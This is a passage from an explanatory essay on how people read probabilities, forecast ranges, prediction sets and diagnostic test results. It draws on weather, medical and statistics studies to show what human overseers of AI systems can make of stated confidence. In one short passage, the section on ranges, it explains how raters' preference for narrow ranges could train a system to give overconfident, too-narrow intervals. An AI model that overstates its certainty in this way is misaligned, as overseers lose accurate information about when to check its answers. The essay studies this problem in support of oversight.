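| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

A person would trust "very likely" more than "I think", which would have been a mistake with this model. The model is old, and its fitted values run from exactly 0% for "likely" to exactly 100% for "absolutely certain", so the order of the phrases is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Duan and colleagues found that a table fitted to one model was still somewhat useful for others. A developer could therefore translate a model's phrases into numbers for overseers, who would otherwise have to read them as ordinary English.

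### Salting the roads

People can have only a vague idea of what a percentage means and still make better decisions with it. To test whether a percentage helps, researchers have to give people decisions with known costs. Mark Roulston and colleagues devised such a task in 2006, and Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington developed it further.

In LeClerc's version, 304 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, in which case the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The manager should therefore have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above the decision threshold of 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. LeClerc did not tell the students this rule.

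Every student saw a single forecast temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw that chance as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The fourth also saw a computer system's advice on whether to salt, which always followed the 17% rule. The temperature forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. In both halves, the stated chances of freezing matched how often it froze.

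Luck affects how much money a player ends up with, so LeClerc calculated the expected cost of each decision and compared it with that of the best possible decision. The table gives the average excess cost per night for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

| What students saw besides the temperature | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 |
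| Advice on whether to salt | $127 | $459 |
| Percentage chance of freezing | $91 | $355 |
| Number of days in 100 | $89 | $320 |

Both ways of stating the probability helped, and the difference between them was not significant. They helped because a temperature alone doesn't tell the manager how likely freezing is. A forecast of 34°F implies a larger risk if forecasts are often far off than if they are usually close. When the forecasts became less accurate, the chance of freezing was above 17% every night, so salting was always right. LeClerc compared the two halves using only nights on which salting was right. After the forecasts got worse, salting on those nights rose from 64% to 72% among students who saw a probability and fell from 63% to 58% among those who didn't. The students without a probability had seen the forecasts miss, and apparently concluded that they could ignore them.

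Students who were given a probability understood it but still consistently waited for too high a number before salting. When LeClerc asked the 155 students who saw a chance of freezing about their strategy, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who described a cutoff put it on average at 31%, or at 27 days in 100. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who knew it salted less often than students who had only the temperature. A 20% chance seems small, and it takes a calculation to see that it justifies spending $1,000.

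The benefit also depended on seeing the more accurate forecasts first. Among students who saw the less accurate ones first, being given a probability made no significant difference, and these students continued to do worse even after the forecasts improved.

The advice matters for AI oversight because a "check this" flag works in the same way. The advice used the right threshold and always recommended the right action, yet students who had it did not do significantly better than students with the temperature alone. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the calculation behind the advice to some students and its long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation improved their decisions. In a third experiment, the average cost per night was $1,034 for students given both the advice and a percentage probability, and $1,121 for students with the temperature alone.

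People likely ignored the advice in part because it so often seemed wrong. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a later paper by LeClerc and Joslyn, in which 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms when the advice was set at the proper level. Adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and the quality of decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. Someone told only to salt sees a system that is usually wrong, because there is no figure such as "20%" to explain why most such nights pass without ice.

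People may also resist a threshold that someone else has chosen. Morss and colleagues, at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, gave people similar problems about frost and floods, stating the cost of protection and the loss from damage, to find the probability at which they would act. LeClerc cites work by Morss among the evidence that people differ in the risks they will tolerate, and suggests that a probability lets them apply their own standard.

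### How widely the benefit holds

The road-salting results fit a large body of evidence. In Roulston's original game, players who saw how uncertain each forecast was made more money, with less variation, than players who knew only the typical error. But Mylne reports that few players came close to the best possible result, and that stating the chance of freezing brought no further gain for players who already had the range of likely temperatures.

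Most of these players were students. To reach other people, the Met Office and academic partners put a game online in which players ran an ice-cream business and chose when and where to sell. More than 8,000 people took part. Those who were shown the chance of rain did better on average than those who were shown only a weather symbol, who tended to overestimate the chance of rain. A specific percentage also worked better than a rating of high, medium or low. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that the benefits do not depend on higher education and extend to a broad range of users.

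Ripberger and colleagues (2022) identified 327 relevant studies for *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, the most thorough survey of the field. They conclude that average people can make sense of probabilities if forecasters present them with care, that decisions generally improve as a result, and that forecasters' fear of confusing the public is unfounded. This is strong support for publishing the numbers, but the finding combines outcomes that are not equally valuable. Nearly all the studies they reviewed found better decisions, more trust or more understanding. More trust is good only if the forecast is reliable, and the confidence that AI systems state is often unreliable.

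### Better than whom?

Many psychologists have a much lower opinion of people's ability to reason with probabilities, and much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares people with. According to LeClerc, the older research compared people using probabilities with an ideal reasoner, while the newer research compares them with people who don't have probabilities. Joslyn and LeClerc (2013) gave *Decisions With Uncertainty*, their account of the newer work, the subtitle "The Glass Half Full". A project report on Grantome, a website about research grants, acknowledges that participants' decisions were not economically optimal but says they did improve.

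The salting experiment supports both sides, because a probability improved students' decisions but still left them well short of the ideal. Averaged over all the nights in the table, students given only a temperature fell short by $330 a night. The shortfall was $223 for students given a percentage and $205 for those given a number of days in 100, so the probability removed about a third of it.

Neither side emphasises a third comparison, with a manager who ignores the forecasts and salts every night. That manager would have paid $1,000 each time. This policy is the best possible one for the less accurate forecasts and costs only $76 more than the best one for the more accurate forecasts. Students who saw a probability did worse than this policy in both halves of the experiment, and so did students in the third experiment who had both a probability and correct advice.

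LeClerc's payment scheme may explain part of this. Students received a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount that salting every night would leave. A student who salted every night therefore earned no more than one who gambled and lost, so skipping the salt on some nights may have been a sensible way to try to win money. This weakens any comparison with the ideal or with the blanket rule, but it affects the comparison between groups less, since they all played under the same scheme.

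The same pattern could easily arise in oversight. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the ideal overseer checked the 200 answers marked 60%, for a total cost of $600. Another overseer might accept every answer when she has no percentages, at a cost of $1,200. If seeing the percentages leads her to check 50 of the 200 doubtful answers at random, she pays $50 for the checks and lets through 60 errors among the other doubtful answers and 40 among the rest, for a total cost of $1,050. That is $150 less than before, but $450 more than the ideal and $50 more than the $1,000 it would have cost to check every answer.

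The right comparison depends on the decision. A weather service choosing between printing "30%" and printing a cloud symbol should compare people who see the number with people who don't, and there the evidence favours the number. A developer who relies on an overseer to catch dangerous errors could instead use, for example, a blanket rule or a fixed cutoff, and so needs to know whether a person reading percentages does better than such alternatives.

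### Election forecasts, and what weather users have

A probability can mislead readers badly when they confuse it with another percentage, as can happen with election forecasts. A forecaster can report the share of the vote a candidate will probably get or the chance that the candidate will win, and these can differ widely. Suppose a candidate in a two-person race is likely to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points. The candidate's chance of winning is then about 84%. If the expected share is 50.5%, with the same standard error, the chance is about 60%. A reader who mistakes that 60% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide in a race that is nearly even. In experiments, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (*Projecting Confidence*, 2020) found that forecasts of the chance of winning confused many people and made them more certain of the result.

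This mistake matters more than the misreadings of rain, because it makes a narrow lead look safe, and someone who thinks the result is settled has less reason to vote. Overseers could misread an AI's stated confidence in the same way, because the share of an answer that is right is also a percentage. In the earlier example of a hundred-clause contract, if each clause has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that they all are is about 0.6%. An overseer who applies the 95% to the whole document will sign a contract that almost certainly contains at least one unsound clause.

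People who use weather forecasts have several advantages over voters and overseers. They find out the next day whether it rained, and over the years they see hundreds of forecasts come true or fail. LeClerc suggests that this is why people expect some error even when a forecast gives a single temperature. Most people also know how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella, and rain is easy to recognise. An overseer may never learn whether the contract she approved was sound, may have no clear idea what a bad clause would cost, and may find that experts disagree about whether the clause is bad.

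Feedback alone doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. The students who salted roads saw the actual temperature after every choice and still waited for too high a probability before salting. *Weathering Climate Change*, an experiment in which farmers played games based on probabilistic forecasts, found that those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecast. False alarms are unavoidable when an error is much worse than an unneeded precaution. If an overseer needs at least 90% confidence to accept an answer unchecked, answers marked 85% are worth checking, but 17 out of every 20 of those checks will find nothing wrong if the number is calibrated.

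## How people read ranges and prediction sets

A percentage suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain or whether a contract is sound. If the question is how much or how long, a forecaster can express uncertainty by giving a range. If there are several possible answers, an AI system can give a short list that probably includes the right one. Readers often misunderstand what a range describes, and they have to work out for themselves how to choose from a list.

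### Three ranges that look alike

Suppose an AI system predicts how many hours a lawyer will need to check a contract. It has records of 900 similar contracts, which took 40 hours on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the times follow a bell curve. From these records it can report three quite different ranges, each labeled "95%".

| Question | 95% range |
|---|---|
| How long do such contracts take on average? | 39 to 41 hours |
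| How long will the next one take? | 11 to 69 hours |
| What is the chance that the next one takes under 48 hours? | 67% to 73% |

The range for the average is narrow because most of the variation cancels out over 900 contracts. The standard error of the average is 15/√900, or half an hour. The next contract is a single case, so nothing cancels. With 100 times as many records, the ranges for the average and for the probability would shrink to a tenth of their width, but the range for the next contract would stay the same.

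A manager who takes "39 to 41 hours" as a forecast for the next contract and books a lawyer for 41 hours will run out of time on 47% of contracts. She has to book 65 hours to have enough time on 95% of them.

The range around the probability often makes no difference to a decision. A manager who has to act now and wants the lowest average cost should use her best estimate of 70% whether the range is 67–73% or 50–90%. The range matters when she can wait, because a wide range means that more evidence could move her estimate far enough to change her decision.

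### Experts who mistake an average for a single case

Economists often summarise data with a regression, which fits a line showing how much one quantity changes on average when another changes. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, asked 257 academic economists what such a summary implied for single outcomes. The working-paper version, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), gives the questions. In one example, each extra unit of investment raised the payoff by 1.001 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.936 to 1.067 for that average effect. Individual payoffs varied around the line with a standard deviation of 29.

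The economists had to estimate the probability that a person who invested one unit would get a payoff above 0.936. It is 51%, because the scatter of individual outcomes, 29, is far larger than the effect of investing one unit. They also had to estimate how much a person must invest to be 95% sure of a positive payoff, which is about 47 units. Some economists saw only the statistics that journals usually print, some also saw a scatter plot of the individual outcomes and the size of the scatter, and others saw only the plot.

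| Error | Usual statistics | Statistics and plot | Plot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the 51% chance above 80% | 60% | 63% | 9% |
| Said that under 10 units would be enough | 72% | 61% | 3% |

The economists who saw only the plot made far fewer errors than those who saw the usual statistics and took about half as long, though many complained that they had too little information. Adding the plot to the statistics helped more when the data were noisier, but 41% still said that under 10 units would be enough. Accuracy was not related to academic rank or frequent use of regression, though statisticians and econometricians did better than average. Only 9% of the economists Soyer and Hogarth invited completed the survey, and each group had fewer than 50 people, so the rates are rough. But the difference between seeing statistics and seeing individual outcomes is too large for these limits to explain.

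An overseer could easily make the same mistake about an AI system. If a developer reports that the system is right 88% of the time, give or take one point, that margin applies to the average over many answers, and the next answer may still be one of the 12% that are wrong.

Researchers also have trouble with confidence intervals for averages. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a chart until two averages were just far enough apart to be significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about what the chart's error bars meant. Many did not adequately distinguish a 95% confidence interval from a bar showing one standard error, which is only about half as long.

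The best-known survey is *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), in which Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues told 120 psychology researchers and 476 students that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. Respondents then marked six statements about the interval as true or false. All six were false by the strict definition, under which 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true average if researchers repeated the study many times. The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, and first-year students who had never studied statistical inference accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six.

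These results may exaggerate the problem. Someone who marked the six statements at random would accept three on average, and one statement, that we can be 95% confident that the true average is between 0.1 and 0.4, is close to the way many people would express the correct definition in everyday language. Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents may have read the statements in a way that made them correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues defended the original conclusion in their reply, *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015). The economists' mistake is worse for practical decisions. Someone who thinks that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the average may not be far wrong, but someone who thinks it contains 95% of individual outcomes can be wrong by a factor of 30, as in the contract example.

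### How the public reads a forecast range

Ranges for single outcomes can help people who have no statistical training. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments with forecasts that gave a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. People who saw the range were better at identifying unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower spread of outcomes, and were more decisive than people who saw a single temperature.

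Drawing the range as a bracket led some readers to take its top for the daytime high and its bottom for the night-time low. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review from the University of Washington, uses the term "deterministic construal error" for mistaking a picture of uncertainty for one of a definite quantity. People who think a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the day make much the same mistake. The review also cites hurricane maps, where a widening cone shows that the storm's path is harder to predict further ahead. Some people thought the cone meant that the storm would do more damage over time. Few experiments can detect this kind of error, because researchers usually tell participants in advance that the picture shows uncertainty.

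The way a forecast is presented affects how much uncertainty people see in it, but may not affect what they do. Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts*, asked 138 people to choose a ship for a strait that was often frozen. They could pick a small ship for £1,000, which could break ice up to a metre thick, or a large one for £5,000, which could break much thicker ice. Choosing the small ship when the ice was too thick cost another £8,000. When the chance of ice over a metre thick was 30%, people who saw a separate line for each run of the forecasting model gave a range of possible thicknesses that was 1.60 metres wide on average, compared with 1.48 metres for a box plot, 1.38 for a chart with shaded bands and 1.18 for a sentence stating the probability. The box plot and the shaded bands showed the same percentiles.

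None of these formats led to consistently better choices of ship. On average, experts made 1.81 good choices out of three and non-experts made 1.67, compared with 1.5 expected from tossing a coin. The scoring was flawed, though, because Mulder and colleagues put the threshold for hiring the large ship at 56% when their costs imply 50%. Either ship was therefore a reasonable choice for one of the three forecasts.

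Other studies do find that format matters. In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, people substantially overestimated probabilities read from summary charts, and were least biased when they saw a line for each model run. A wildfire study in the Washington review found that coloured maps and text led to similar decisions when people had time to think, but that the maps led to better decisions under time pressure. An overseer with a long queue of answers to approve may be under similar pressure.

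### Why an honest range can look like ignorance

A forecaster can be right more often by giving a wider range, but a very wide range is not useful. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C doesn't help anyone decide what to pack. In 1995, the psychologists Yaniv and Foster described this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and found that people sometimes preferred a narrow range that missed the right answer to a wide one that contained it.

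Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues tested how people judge such ranges in five experiments with 923 participants (*Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*). In a typical question, one team of scientists predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and another predicted 2.2 to 5.4°C. The wider range contains the narrower one, so it must be at least as likely to be correct. Most people said that the wider range conveyed more uncertainty, which fairly describes what the scientists knew. But when asked which range was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wider one. The others chose a narrower range or, in some versions, said that the two were equally certain.

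When readers know nothing about a forecaster's record, a narrow range is some evidence of expertise, because people who know more can usually be more precise. But readers' preference for narrow ranges rewards forecasters for overstating what they know. In the contract example, an honest 90% range for the next contract is 15 to 65 hours. A competing system that gives a 90% range of 30 to 50 hours will be wrong half the time, yet it will probably look more knowledgeable until somebody checks its record. If raters choose between the two ranges during training, before anyone knows how long the contracts took, their choices could teach a system to give ranges that are too narrow.

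### How to build a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. The usual way to make one is conformal prediction, which turns a system's confidence into such a list by testing that confidence on past cases. For example, an AI system might give a probability to each possible diagnosis of a skin complaint, and its developer might want the list to include the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time.

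1. The developer collects cases with known diagnoses that the system did not see in training. A real application would use hundreds, but nine are enough to show the method.
2. She scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the system did badly. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
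3. She adds one to the number of cases and multiplies by 80%, which gives eight, and takes the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, as the cutoff. (If the result is not a whole number, she rounds it up.)
4. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that would score 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

If the system gives a new patient a 45% chance of eczema, 35% of psoriasis, 15% of ringworm and 5% of melanoma, the list is "eczema, psoriasis". If it gives another patient a 92% chance of eczema, the list is just "eczema". A longer list usually means the system is less sure.

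The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine earlier ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It falls in the lowest eight places 80% of the time, and whenever it does, the right diagnosis is on her list. The system's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to hold, but the lists get longer if they are poor. The developer does need cases that have known answers and resemble the new ones, so the method doesn't solve the problem of work that nobody can check.

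### A guarantee about the average case

Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average, and the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of case. Suppose a system is meant to include the right answer in 90% of cases and, out of 1,000 cases, gives a single answer in 800 and a longer list in 200. If 780 of the single answers are right and 120 of the longer lists contain the right answer, the system has met its target, with 900 successes. But 40% of the longer lists omit the right answer, and these are the cases in which an overseer most needs help.

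Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee a given success rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data. A developer can get closer by setting separate targets for groups, such as patients of different ages, but this takes more labelled cases. Some medical papers have nevertheless described conformal prediction as a "personalised" measure of uncertainty. This treats a success rate for a method as a fact about one result, which is the mistake Hoekstra and colleagues tested for.

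### What people do with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on whether conformal prediction sets help people, with 600 participants and 42,500 responses. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in an online comment, or classified what a name in a sentence referred to. For each task in the main experiment, 50 people worked without help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and the researchers matched them to the three-answer lists so that both contained the right answer equally often.

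People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given either no help or a fixed list of three. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, against 55.4% for people given fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. They made people significantly faster only on the task with names, perhaps because the time it takes to read a list can offset the time saved by choosing from fewer answers.

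The model alone did better than people with its help on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, its top answer was right 67.2% of the time. The sets contained the right answer in 92% of cases, so in about a third of all cases people were shown the right answer and chose another. This is probably partly because Cresswell and colleagues did not show which answer in the set the model favoured. On the photograph task, people with the model's help did better than the model alone, but they tended to do worse than unaided people on objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages, batteries and buckets.

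The experiment is good evidence that a list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty is more useful than a fixed-length list. No group saw a single answer with a calibrated percentage, so the experiment can't show whether a set is better than that. The tasks also had only 10 or 20 possible answers, all known in advance, while an overseer checking a long contract has no such list.

### No single best way to use a set

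A person who has a calibrated probability and no other relevant information can decide by comparing it with her threshold for acting. Hullman and colleagues argue that because a prediction set gives her no such probability, the best way to use one is not fully defined, even for someone who knows nothing that the model doesn't. Suppose a doctor, before seeing any advice, puts a patient's chance of eczema at 1/2, psoriasis at 1/3 and ringworm at 1/6. The system then gives her the set "psoriasis, ringworm", produced by a method designed to include the correct diagnosis 95% of the time.

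She might divide the 95% between psoriasis and ringworm according to her earlier beliefs, which gives them 63% and 32% and leaves 5% for eczema. She might treat the two as equally likely, at 50% each. Or she might ignore the odds and choose the treatment whose worst outcome, for either condition, is least bad. These approaches can lead to different treatments. A 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues shows that the third is best for someone who wants to guard against bad outcomes and knows only the set and its success rate. To minimise average losses, she would need to know how often each diagnosis turns out to be right when the system gives this particular set, and she can't work that out from the set and the 95%.

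People use prediction sets in different ways. In an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their choices. In another study, some clinicians said they would use a set to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. That is risky if the set leaves out unlikely conditions. In the skin example, the set left out melanoma because its probability was only 5%, but a doctor who saw that 5% might well have sent the patient to a specialist.

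One way to remove the ambiguity is to make people choose from the list. Straitouri and Rodriguez found in 2023 that people labelled images more accurately under this rule than when they could choose any answer. The rule stops people from rejecting a good list, but it also stops them from correcting a list that leaves out the right answer, and making such corrections is one of the main reasons to have an overseer.

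## How doctors judge the probability of disease from test results

A doctor has to combine a test result with what she already knew about the patient, much as an overseer has to combine a stated probability with her own evidence. Doctors are trained to do this and get plenty of practice, but many still misjudge the base rate (how common a disease is) or ignore it when told it.

### The screening problem

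Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects every case, but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, divides the chance of being ill and testing positive by the chance of testing positive for any reason:

(1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 2%.

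Counting people gives the same answer more easily. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive. That makes about 51 positive results, only one of them from a person with the disease.

The usual wrong answer is 95%, which is the chance that a healthy person tests negative. The test is still informative, since a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 2%. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the same result would raise it to 69%.

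The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a test result. It is how many times more likely the result is in a sick person than in a healthy one, which here is 100%/5%, or 20. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 999, which is again a probability of about 2%. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes addition.

### Estimates from 553 practitioners

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, about half of them doctors still in specialist training. Each read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table shows the median estimates and, in brackets, the range that the medical evidence supports.

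| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

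Morgan and colleagues describe doctors' estimates of the probability of disease as 2 to 10 times too high, but some were further off. For example, the median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before a mammogram was about 20 times the true figure.

They attribute most of the error to the starting probability, and the pneumonia case shows why. A doctor who started at 80% and updated correctly would reach 91% after a positive X-ray and 57% after a negative one. The median answers, 95% and 50%, were not far from those figures. With the exercise test, practitioners also greatly overrated the test itself. Someone who started at 10% should have reached about 20% after a positive result, but the median answer was 70%. With mammograms, practitioners gave too little weight to a negative result. Their median estimate was 5% both before and after it, although it should have cut the odds of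 cancer to a quarter or less of their earlier value.

The survey also included the screening problem above, with all the figures supplied. The median answer was 95%, and at least three-quarters of the practitioners said 95% or more. They ignored the base rate they had been given, whereas in the pneumonia case they had started from a wrong base rate but made reasonable use of it.

*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports how 414 family physicians in Istanbul estimated the probability of disease in six cases. The median estimate was too high in every case. After a positive smear test for cervical cancer, the physicians put the chance of cancer at 50%, when the evidence supported 0.14%. Their closest estimate was for COVID-19 after a positive test, at 99% when the evidence supported 95.4%. On a control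 question that gave the prevalence and the accuracy of the test, the median answer was 95%, when the correct answer was 2%.

Some of the "true" answers in such surveys are doubtful. Ataç and colleagues put the chance of COVID-19 at up to 56% before a test and 0.04% after a negative one. For a negative result to lower the chance that much, the test would have to miss only about one infection in 3,000, and real tests miss far more. The physicians' estimate of 50% after a negative test was surely too high, but by less than the comparison with 0.04% suggests.

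Doctors may also reason better about patients than about written cases. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) studied physicians as they treated possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. These physicians overestimated the chance of pneumonia too, but they sensibly gave more weight to symptoms that revealed more, and they appeared to use base rates correctly.

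### Whether the number includes the cost of a missed disease

An inflated estimate need not lead to a bad decision. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024), Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues suggest that the practitioners in Morgan's survey may have known the risks well enough but reported a number closer to how strongly they felt they should act. Missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up, so that number would be higher than the probability of disease.

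In their model, the odds a doctor reports are the true odds of disease multiplied by how many times worse it is to miss a real disease than to act on a false alarm. Suppose the chance of breast cancer is 6% and a miss is 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for acting is then 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%, so acting and waiting are about equally good. A doctor who reports "50%" would in effect be correctly saying that whether to act is a toss-up.

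Nixon and colleagues worked out which cost ratios would explain the survey answers and got 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease. They also estimated a ratio of 14.7 for pneumonia from older research on doctors' attitudes to the disease, which is close to the 15.8 from the survey. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly.

There are reasons to doubt that this hypothesis explains most of the error. The screening problem doesn't name the disease, so it gives doctors little harm to factor in, and their answers were still far off. A constant ratio of harms would also multiply the odds equally before and after a test, so it should not affect how much doctors change their estimates when they see the result. But with the exercise test, the median practitioner multiplied the odds by 21 after a positive result, when the evidence supports a factor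 of 2 to 2.7. The hypothesis could still hold if the ratio of harms rises after a positive result, perhaps because the next step is now treatment instead of another test.

The practitioners' answers to the urine case are hard to defend on either reading. The patient had bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of infection, and guidelines advise against antibiotics for such patients because they do no good. *Exploration of Primary Care Clinician Attitudes and Cognitive Characteristics* (Baghdadi, Korenstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that 71% of the practitioners would have prescribed them anyway. Those who would prescribe put the chance of infection at 90%, compared with 15% among those who would not. Nixon and colleagues left this case out of their analysis because of concerns about the survey data.

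Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking doctors for a probability, a decision and the relative harm of each error, and then telling them the true probability. Doctors who had misjudged the risk should often change their decisions, while those who had included the harms in their probability estimates should not, because they already knew the risk.

The closest experiment is in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (2022). Cai, Ebell and colleagues gave 202 American clinicians descriptions of patients with possible flu. The clinicians estimated the chance of flu and chose whether to rule it out, see the patient in person or start treatment by phone. They then saw the probability from a validated risk score, the result of a home test and the updated probability, and chose again. Their own estimates were too high in 56% of cases. They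 began treating at a probability of about 63% when they used their own estimates and about 59% when they used the supplied ones. If they had built into their own estimates a judgment that missing a case was 16 times as bad as treating unnecessarily, they should have begun treating at a supplied probability of about 10%.

So these clinicians seem to have used "probability" in the same sense as the risk score and to have estimated it wrongly. About half of the decisions changed, but this is weaker evidence because the clinicians received a new test result at the same time as the corrected probability. Flu is also less frightening than cancer, so they had less reason to inflate their estimates.

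In *Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities*, Heckerling, Tape and Wigton (1992) collected estimates from 52 physicians who ordered chest X-rays for 886 emergency patients, and asked the physicians how bad each kind of error would be. If regret over missed cases inflated the estimates, the physicians who felt it most should have reported higher probabilities. They reported lower ones for the patients they sent for X-rays. These physicians, too, seem to have kept the probability separate and lowered their threshold for ordering an X-ray, as decision theory recommends.

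Patient outcomes are better evidence still, because they don't depend on what doctors say. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used records of 246,265 emergency visits to one hospital to predict which patients would benefit from tests for a heart attack. A doctor who judges risk accurately but greatly fears missing a heart attack will test too many people, but she won't pass over the patients at highest risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer judged 62% of the tests too expensive for the benefit they brought, yet many high-risk patients went untested and later had heart problems at rates above the level at which guidelines call for testing. Fear of missing a heart attack can't easily explain both errors, so doctors must often misjudge the risk itself.

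Even when doctors include the harm of errors in their probability estimates, the estimates will mislead anyone else who uses them. If missing a disease is 16 times as bad as acting unnecessarily, and a doctor multiplies the odds of disease by 16 to reflect this, a true risk of 1% becomes a reported 14%. A colleague who takes the 14% literally and applies the correct threshold of 6% will act when she should wait, because both the estimate and the threshold account for the greater harm of missing the disease.

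### Counts, diagrams and training

The best-studied remedy is to replace percentages with counts of people, as in the second solution to the screening problem. Psychologists call these "natural frequencies". McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. A recent review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), gives the average share of people who solved such problems in their meta-analysis:

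| Format | Without a diagram | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 4% | 26% |
| Counts of people | 24% | 47% |

About six times as many people get the answer right when they see the information as counts, but three-quarters still get it wrong. More than half get it wrong even when they also see a diagram.

Counts help because they already include the base rate. The reader needs only to know how many sick people and how many healthy people test positive. Some psychologists think the human mind evolved to handle counts of events, while others think counts simply make it easier to see how one group fits inside another. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sirota and colleagues that favours the second view. Students who trained with diagrams did about equally well whether the wording used frequencies or chances. After the training, 64–74% answered correctly, and about 55%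 did so a week later.

In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that presenting the figures as counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Clinicians may gain more from a graph. Ataç and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians made successful estimates 8% of the time when they were given a test's error rates, 34% with its likelihood ratio and 73% with a graph.

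Training can bring larger gains, at least for a while. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* describes a randomised trial in two South Korean medical schools, where a 15-minute video taught students to use either counts or the formula. Fenwick and colleagues report that accuracy afterwards was about 86% with both. In another study they review, almost none of the medical students could solve such problems before a one-hour class. Two months later, 47% of those taught to use counts could, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. These students were given the base rate in textbook problems, so the training would not have corrected the practitioners who put the chance of pneumonia at 80% before the X-ray.

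### When an AI system does the sum

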